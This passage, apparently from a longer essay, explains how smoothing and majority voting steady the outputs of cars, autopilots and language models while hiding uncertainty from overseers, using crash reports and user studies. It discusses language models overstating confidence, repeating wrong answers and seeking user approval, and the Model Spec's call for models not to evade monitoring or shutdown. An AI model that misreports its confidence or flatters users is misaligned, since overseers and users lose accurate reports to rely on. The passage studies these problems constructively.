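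Designers can reduce the danger by having the car release the brakes at a lower probability of a hazard than the one that triggers them. For example, it could brake when the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 1%, the threshold from the earlier example, and hold the brakes until the chance falls below 0.2%. It would still react immediately to a new hazard, but it wouldn't repeatedly brake and release while the estimate hovers around 1%.

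### Averaging over time

Hysteresis changes how the software acts on an estimate. A filter changes the estimate itself. An exponential filter blends each new reading into a running average:

sₜ = (1 − α)sₜ₋₁ + αxₜ

Here xₜ is the new reading, sₜ is the smoothed estimate and α is the weight of the new reading. With α at 0.2, the latest reading contributes 20% of the estimate, the one before it 16%, and so on. If the errors are independent, the filter multiplies their standard deviation by √(α / (2 − α)), or one third when α is 0.2.

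If the true score is 0.55 and the car uses a single threshold of 0.50, about 16% of raw readings fall below the threshold. Filtering gives the car a better estimate, so only about 0.1% of filtered readings fall below it and the car wavers less.

A filter also reacts slowly to sudden changes. After n updates, its output reflects 1 − 0.8ⁿ of the change, which is 67% after five updates and 91% after 11. At ten updates a second, it takes 1.1 seconds to reflect 90% of the change, and a car traveling at 45 mph covers 22 meters in that time.

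Filters work less well on errors that persist. If the correlation between consecutive errors is 0.9, the same filter reduces their standard deviation by only 17%. It doesn't reduce a constant error at all. If a badly aligned camera places every pedestrian half a meter too far to the left, the filtered position will be half a meter off too, and will look more reliable than the unfiltered one because it moves around less.

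### Voting among a model's answers

Developers can smooth a language model's output by drawing several answers to a question and returning the most common one. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. Two single answers will differ 48% of the time. But a majority vote over 101 samples returns the first answer about 98% of the time, so two votes will differ about 4% of the time.

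Voting can make a model much more accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early example in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting can help even when most samples are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are spread across several options. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, a vote over 101 samples will almost always pick the right answer.

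But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time and the right one 30%, the same vote lowers accuracy on that question from 30% to about 11%. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that voting reduces random variation but cannot detect systematic bias. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting made small models less accurate on most hard science problems. Developers have to test the model on questions with known answers to find out how often its most common answer is wrong.

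Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven ways of doing this with eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

A user who sees only the winning answer can't tell a 60/40 split from a unanimous vote. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) found that the size of the majority tracks accuracy, so hiding it removes useful information. But *TrAC* (2026) points out that even a unanimous vote can reflect a repeated error.

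### Training for consistency

Voting takes a lot of compute because the model has to answer each question many times. Developers can instead train a model to give its most common answer more often. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses debates between several agents to do this. It notes that setting the temperature to zero also makes a model almost perfectly consistent, but often produces worse answers. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) trains models to give the same answer across languages. After this training, the models came close to their best accuracy with fewer votes.

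This kind of training can raise accuracy while making errors harder to notice. Suppose a model answers a set of questions that each have two possible answers. It gives its preferred answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right on 60% of the questions, so a single answer is right 52% of the time. If training makes the model give the same preferred answers 99% of the time, its accuracy rises to about 60%.

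Before the training, a user who asked one of these questions twice would get two different answers 48% of the time. Afterwards, this would happen only 2% of the time. The model used to give its most common answer 60% of the time, which matched its 60% chance of being right. Now it gives its most common answer 99% of the time but is still right only about 60% of the time.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, language models often overstate their confidence, and reinforcement learning can make this worse. That evidence concerns confidence expressed in words and reinforcement learning in general, so it doesn't show that training for consistent answers always harms calibration. *Position* proposes training a model so that its stated confidence matches its later performance,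 which is a different kind of consistency from always giving the same answer.

### Better estimates and steadier outputs

Whether smoothing helps an overseer depends on how many errors it corrects and how useful the wavering it removes was. In the earlier example about when to override, a system was right in 900 of 1,000 cases and wavered in 130, including 40 of its 100 errors. The table compares three versions of that system. In one column, the user answers alone whenever the system wavers and is right in 80% of those cases. In the other, the user can look up the right answer whenever the system wavers.

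| | Errors corrected by smoothing | Cases with visible wavering | Right if the user answers alone | Right if the user looks it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 | 130 | 914 | 940 |
| Steadier output only | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Better estimate | 20 | 0 | 920 | 920 |

Smoothing that only steadies the output makes both users worse off. Smoothing that also improves the estimate helps the user who has to answer alone, because it corrects more than the 14 errors that user could have prevented by watching for wavering. It still leaves the user with a reliable source worse off, because that user could have used the wavering to catch all 40 errors. A safety driver who can look at the road is often in a similar position to the user with a reliable source.

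Many smoothing methods partly improve the estimate and partly just steady the output. A filter improves the estimate if the errors are random, but only delays the response to a real change. Voting corrects errors on some questions and entrenches them on others. Setting the temperature to zero mostly just steadies the output, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Autopilots that compensated until they reached a limit

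Aviation offers older examples of steady behavior that concealed a problem. *The "Problem" of Automation*, by the cognitive scientist Norman (1989), is a well-known discussion of them. The autopilots in these cases made the flight look steady by working harder and harder to control the aircraft, not by hiding indecision.

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The remaining engines pushed the plane to the right, and the autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel to the left. The table uses flight-recorder data from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

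| Time | Control wheel | Plane's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50. The plane rolled over and dived, and the captain regained control only at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

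Until 10:13:43, the plane's bank hardly changed, while the control wheel angle needed to maintain it more than tripled. Someone watching only the plane's attitude would have seen no sign that the autopilot was nearing the limit of what it could correct. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

Masking doesn't explain the last minute, though. Once the autopilot reached its limit, the plane began to roll and the captain's attitude indicator showed it, but he was concentrating on the falling airspeed. Norman writes that the crew had too little time to find the cause and act once the autopilot reached its limit. The NTSB had found that they had more than enough time overall, because they lost control more than three minutes after the engine lost thrust. It named the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and failure to monitor the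 instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

Norman also describes a fuel leak on a three-engine airliner, reported in 1987. The second officer noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling although all three engines were drawing from a different tank. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from the cabin, and meanwhile saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the crew switched the autopilot off, the plane began to roll. The leak had left the plane about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance.

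A similar problem contributed to the 1994 crash of an ATR-72 near Chicago, summarized in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006). The crew could see ice on the wings but did not know that the autopilot was countering the plane's tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disconnected automatically, and the plane rolled sharply to the right. The crew could not recover.

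### Information that is visible but unnoticed

Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." The plane would have flown just as steadily, but the captain would have known about the extra effort. Norman therefore blames the accidents on a lack of feedback, not on automation itself.

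The autopilots did provide some feedback, because they turned the same control wheels the pilots used. In the fuel-leak case, any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel move, but nobody noticed until after the second officer raised the alarm about the fuel. In the China Airlines case, the NTSB noted that the wheel was outside the captain's regular instrument scan.

While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer had read the report of the original incident but still didn't notice the wheel. This was a single trial, but it suggests that an overseer can miss a warning that is in plain sight. Wavering might work better than a slowly turning wheel because a sudden change is easier to notice than a gradual one.

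Norman's other case, which involved no automation, was a commuter plane that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated while landing. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low and received no reply, but this captain rarely replied to anyone, so his silence didn't signal that anything was wrong. A system that always looks steady creates the same difficulty, because an overseer can't tell from its steadiness whether it is working well.

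According to Norman, designers often leave out feedback because the automation can work without it. Designers could easily program an autopilot to report that it was compensating too much, but in 1989 nobody knew how to build one that would recognize and explain any unusual situation. Adding an alarm to every instrument wasn't a good solution either, because pilots already had too many unreliable alarms.

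### Changing classifications in the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table summarizes the record in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

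| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
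| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, the record of where it had been. A pedestrian walking at a typical pace of 1.4 meters per second moves 2.8 meters in two seconds, enough to show that they are crossing the road. Without that history, the software relied on assumptions about the new class. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it.

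Between 5.6 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the car's speed stayed between 44 and 45 mph. The car needed no smoothing to stay steady as the classifications changed, because all the predicted paths were outside its own path and so led to the same decision to keep going. To anyone inside, the car would have seemed to be driving normally.

Better smoothing might have prevented the crash. An object's past positions would have helped the software estimate its movement even while the classification was changing, much as a filter uses past readings. Uber made this change after the crash and, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, then ran the updated software on the recorded sensor data. The new version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The update included other changes, so the use of past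 positions may not explain all of the improvement.

### One second of suppressed braking

The car's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when its plan to steer around the woman no longer worked. Uber had programmed it to withhold braking for one second in any emergency, meaning one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. This suppression was deliberate, unlike the earlier changes in classification. During that second, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no alert when the second began.

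Uber told the NTSB that it had adopted this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme maneuvers for no reason. When the second was over, the software still calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its rules did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with only 0.2 seconds left before impact. The car was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit the woman.

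When the delay began, the car was traveling at 43 mph, about 22 meters from the woman. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 27 meters to stop, even if the brakes had reached full force instantly. By a rough calculation, if the rules had allowed immediate braking, the jerk limit would still have kept the impact speed at about 35 mph. With the higher jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and the same maximum braking, the same calculation gives about 23 mph.

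Braking would also have given the woman slightly more time to get out of the way. Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its standard emergency braking system would have responded, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, the system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. In the other three, the car hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph. Uber had switched off Volvo's system whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

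Suppressing action for one second probably made the crash worse, but losing the tracking history caused a longer delay. The NTSB judged that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable" in an experimental system that is likely to make mistakes. It was more critical of combining this delay with the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable.

### The operator's part in the crash

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash without knowing about the changing classifications. The NTSB calculated that a driver could still have stopped by braking about two seconds before impact. But the operator looked down about six seconds before impact and didn't look up until about one second before. A television show was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward the phone.

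The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency, which experiments had already shown to be a common problem when people monitor automation. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the footage.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped assigning each car a second operator, whose job was to follow the car's path on a laptop and record unexpected behavior. A second operator could have done what Norman's imagined first officer did, or at least noticed that the driver was looking at a phone.

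The operator might have looked up if the changing classifications had made the car brake or slow down. But a distracted person may barely feel such a signal, as the phone-playing passengers in Horn and colleagues' study suggest.

An alert might have been more effective, because the software's classification began to alternate 3.8 seconds before impact, about 1.8 seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash. But if the software sounded an alert at every change of classification, operators might get so many that they would learn to ignore them. The number would depend on how often classifications changed on uneventful trips, which the records of one crash can't show.

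### The harm done by false alarms

Designers have good reason to smooth a system that would otherwise give frequent false alarms. In a field study of collision-avoidance systems on trucks, NHTSA found that 98% of the alerts for stationary objects at one company were false. In another NHTSA field test, drivers widely accepted adaptive cruise control but had mixed opinions of forward collision warnings because of false alarms. Their acceptance was not significantly related to how often they received alerts, so giving fewer alerts may not be enough if many of those are still false.

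Needless braking can also cause a crash. Before Tempe, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Being hit from behind was therefore a real risk, but the NTSB does not give the reasons for those crashes, so it is unclear whether the test cars had braked needlessly.

A short delay can prevent many false alarms, depending on how long the errors last. Suppose a detector checks the road ten times a second and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a false detection in each frame. The table shows how often the car would brake needlessly if it waited for several detections in a row. In one column the errors are independent, and in the other each false detection has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame.

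| When the car brakes | Independent errors | Errors that may continue |
|---|---|---|
| At the first detection | 3.6 times an hour | 3.6 times an hour |
| After 2 in a row, 0.1 seconds later | Once in about 2,800 hours | 1.8 times an hour |
| After 10 in a row, 0.9 seconds later | Almost never | Once in about 140 hours |

Waiting a tenth of a second is enough to rule out false detections if the errors are independent. A longer delay helps a lot if they persist, but with a delay of nearly a second, a car at 45 mph travels another 18 meters before it brakes. That delay could be justified only if persistent false detections were common and there was no quicker way to rule them out.

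After Uber removed its braking delay and improved its software, it told the NTSB that hard braking for false emergencies had not increased. This suggests the delay may not have been necessary, but Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so the same false detection is less likely to trigger emergency braking.

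## Acting steadily while reporting uncertainty

A system can act steadily and still report its uncertainty. It can act on a smoothed estimate and report the unsmoothed one through another channel, such as a gauge on a dashboard, a phrase in a chatbot's answer or a log. Norman's call for continual feedback was an early version of this proposal. A robot that shakes when it is bad at a task also warns people, but it has to move worse to do so.

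The earlier comparison of smoothing methods can show what a separate report of uncertainty adds. Smoothing that corrected 20 errors but hid the wavering left users with 920 right answers out of 1,000, although those who could look up answers would have got 940 without it. Suppose the 20 corrected errors were all among the 130 wavering cases, and the system still flags those cases after smoothing. Users who can look up answers get 940 right again. Users who can't now do better to ignore the flags and keep the 920, because the smoothed system is right in 110 of the flagged cases (85%) and they would be right in only 80%.

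These gains require flags that track the system's errors and users who respond to them well. Experiments have mostly tested the users.

### Uncertainty displays in cars

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), people supervised an automated car in a simulator while working on other tasks. Some saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision. They also understood better that the automation could fail, and trusted it more.

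Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, tested a display that continuously showed how well a simulated car could drive itself in snow. The study had 59 Swedish drivers. Compared with drivers who didn't have the display, those who did trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road, but they took control faster when they needed to.

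Drivers handled trouble better in both experiments, even though their trust rose in one and fell in the other. Judging the displays only by trust ratings would have made one look like a success and the other a failure.

Looking away more is sensible only if the display warns of most problems. At the rates in the worked example, a driver who looked up only when a gauge moved would miss 60% of the errors. Researchers can make the display match the automation's difficulties in a simulator because they decide when those occur, but on a real road the display would depend on the car's own estimates.

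Which estimate the display shows also matters. Before the Tempe crash, a gauge of the chance that the road was clear might have barely moved until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software first placed the woman in the car's path. A gauge of how stable the software's classifications were would have moved more than two seconds earlier.

Displays also take effort to use. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze and colleagues (2019) showed uncertainty as a stylized heartbeat with a number beside it while people did a visual search task in an automated car. People adjusted where they looked based on the level of uncertainty, and they took over more safely. But their workload rose significantly, and the display interfered with the search task. A paid safety driver shouldn't have another task to interfere with, though the extra workload could matter over a long shift. An owner who bought the car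 to read on the way to work might turn the display off.

### Hedged answers from a chatbot

A chatbot can report uncertainty in the answer itself. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could use other sources.

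| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges made a significant difference on every row of the table, while general hedges made no significant difference on any. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the AI, so the results don't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear". Beliefs about the AI's ability and honesty hardly changed in any group, so in Lee and See's terms, the first-person hedges changed people's intentions more than their attitude.

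The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Accuracy rose anyway because the AI was right only half the time, while people who searched for themselves were right about three-quarters of the time. When an AI is wrong that often, almost anything that makes people rely on it less will improve their accuracy. The hedges also seem to have worked largely as a general warning, since people in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance.

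In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. People without AI scored 64.7% on the questions the AI got wrong, so hedging reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

These figures give a rough idea of how diagnostic a hedge would have to be in a better system. A hedge costs 3.0 points on right answers and gains 8.4 on wrong ones. If a system is right 90% of the time, hedging improves accuracy on the hedged answers when:

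w / r > (3.0 / 8.4) × (0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 3.2

Here w and r are the shares of wrong and right answers that carry a hedge. For the general wording, which lost 11.7 points and gained 15.2, the ratio of w to r would have to be about 6.9. Zhang and colleagues' models were inconsistent about five times as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so a first-person hedge triggered by inconsistency might help, but a general one might not. The estimates are imprecise, and people may react more strongly to a hedge they rarely see.

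### Whether hedges lead people to check

A hedge helps most if the user then checks a more reliable source. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often people clicked the links in the AI's answers.

A smaller experiment found a much larger effect. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) gave people trivia answers, each with a button that opened a source. People opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. When they opened the source, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

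The study was a pilot with six participants, who were not allowed to search elsewhere, so the button was their only way to check. The figures imply that when people didn't check the source, they accepted nearly all of the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62% of those with matching sources. This is odd, because someone who hasn't opened a source shouldn't be able to tell the difference. Sohn and colleagues did not report how often people ended up with the right answer, which matters because a matching source can support a wrong one.

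How people explain a hedge may affect whether they act on it. Of the 186 people Kim and colleagues showed hedged answers, 102 said the AI had expressed uncertainty because it couldn't answer the question properly. A few said it was avoiding blame or trying to seem human. People who see a hedge as a legal disclaimer have little reason to check that answer more carefully than any other.

Users would be right to ignore hedges that appear on almost every answer. If a chatbot hedges 95% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, a wrong answer is only about 1.06 times as likely to be hedged as a right one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Removing caveats from right answers makes the remaining ones more informative, but removing them equally from right and wrong answers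 only makes the output steadier. The release notes report more accurate answers but give no figures on which caveats were removed.

### Whether stated confidence is accurate

A model can also state its confidence as a number. Developers can test these numbers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). If a model states confidence c and is right with probability p, its average penalty is:

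p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest when a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it says 70% and about 0.27 if it says 95%. By contrast, if an exam gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model does best by always guessing, and it loses nothing by sounding sure.

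The evidence so far is that models often overstate their confidence. Kim and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "Obviously" and "I'm not sure" were poor guides to accuracy. In another study they cite, GPT-3 was taught to express its confidence and was least reliable when it expressed high certainty. Those models are old, but *Position* described overconfidence as a continuing problem in 2026. Measuring how often a model's answers agree with each other, instead of using its own confidence estimate, doesn't necessarily solve this, because a model can keep repeating a wrong answer, as GPT-4.1 often did in Ding's study.

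Showing an overstated confidence estimate can do more harm than showing none. Suppose a chatbot says it is 95% sure of each of 100 answers but gets only 70 right. A user who would get 80 right alone has good reason to defer to the chatbot, and makes ten more mistakes by doing so. A developer who has tested the chatbot on questions with known answers could correct the displayed figure from 95% to 70%. That correction may stop working when the subject changes, just as the length of a reasoning trace stopped being a reliable signal of error.

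Showing the model's reasoning does not remove the problem, because the text may not describe how the model reached its answer, as with the "thinking" displays that Cox and colleagues tested. Reasoning is still useful when a user can check it, for example by following a full calculation line by line or comparing a quotation with its source. A statement such as "I considered this carefully" gives the user nothing to check. An overseer can probably judge uncertainty better from the spread of ten separate answers than from the model's description of its own thinking.

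### What passengers, safety drivers and auditors need

A robotaxi passenger can't drive the car, so a confidence score is of little use to them, but a short reason for the car's behavior could help. If the car whose passenger got out during the San Francisco blackout was waiting for a reply to a confirmation request, its screen could have shown "Traffic light is out. Waiting for confirmation to cross." If requests were piling up, it could have added an estimate of the wait. The passenger might still have walked, but would have known that the car was waiting for a reply.

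The message has to state what actually stopped the car. If the screen always shows the traffic light as the reason, even when the cause is a faulty sensor, passengers will misjudge when the car has trouble. They may also stop reading the messages.

A safety driver needs a warning early enough to act on. At 45 mph, a car covers about 20 meters a second and needs about 29 meters to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, the car travels another 30 meters. The warning therefore has to come nearly three seconds before the car would reach the hazard at its current speed, even if the software's confidence is still too low for it to brake by itself.

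Early warnings are often false. Suppose a car makes the wrong decision at 10 of 1,000 junctions, and its internal estimates waver during 40% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. A chime for every case of wavering would sound 103 times and catch 4 errors. If severe wavering occurs during 20% of the wrong decisions and 0.1% of the right ones, a chime for only those cases would sound about 3 times and catch 2 errors, so the driver would have good reason to react at once.

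Milder wavering could show on a silent gauge, which the driver can check without being interrupted. The other eight errors would still happen without a chime, so the driver has to keep watching the road.

An auditor has more time than a driver and needs more detail. The table shows part of a log from a hypothetical car that uses the thresholds from the earlier example, 0.60 to go and 0.40 to stop.

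| Update | Unsmoothed score, junction A | Unsmoothed score, junction B | Action at both junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.61 | Go |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | Go |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.57 | Go |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.42 | Go |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | Go |

The two crossings would have felt the same to anyone in the car. With a single threshold of 0.50, the decision would have reversed four times at junction B and never at junction A. A log of only the actions would not show this difference.

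The auditor can use the unsmoothed scores to test whether such hidden reversals help identify unsafe crossings. Suppose reviewers watch 10,000 crossings and judge 100 of them unsafe. Hidden reversals appear in the log for 30 of the unsafe crossings (30%) and 495 of the others (5%). By checking only the 525 crossings with reversals, the auditor would find about one unsafe crossing in every 18, compared with one in 100 overall. Because reversals are six times as common in unsafe crossings as in the others, it might also be justified to give safety drivers a display based on them.

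The other 70 unsafe crossings looked steady even in the log. To find errors like these, auditors also have to review a random sample of steady crossings. A company that saved data only when an alarm went off could not draw that sample.

The log should also record which messages and warnings the car displayed. An auditor could then check whether "Traffic light is out" appeared only when the light was out, and whether the driver got a warning in time. For a chatbot that votes among several answers, the equivalent record would include every answer, the vote count, and the confidence shown to the user.

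### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also publish guidance on how models should express uncertainty. OpenAI includes its guidance in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

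A ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the last. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −5 and −10 points. If the model is right with probability p, a confident answer beats a hedged one when:

10p − 10(1 − p) > 8p − 5(1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 71%, and a hedged answer beats no answer when p is above about 38%. If wrong answers are ten times as harmful, as they might be for a question about drug doses, these thresholds rise to about 96% and 86%. A model following this rule would hedge more on dangerous questions even when it is no less likely to be right, so users couldn't assume that every hedge signals the same level of doubt.

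OpenAI says its August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On October 29, the company announced a larger revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organizes the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

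The revision is also relevant to when a model should keep its answer. By default, models should approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that a model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. By that standard, a model should not change a factual answer just because a user confidently disagrees, though it may have reason to check again. A new argument or document could justify a change. The revised text, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

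KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes another new section, on human oversight, under which models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that models should make their actions legible and flag any disagreement with people's decisions. This is close to the proposal for vehicles, because the model carries out a decision while reporting its doubts to the people responsible.

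OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. It tested several models against the Spec as a whole and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates can't show how well a model reports uncertainty, because the tests also covered matters such as personality and tone, and all of these models came out before the October revision. A more direct test would count how often a model hedges when it is wrong and when it is right, on the kinds of questions that users ask.
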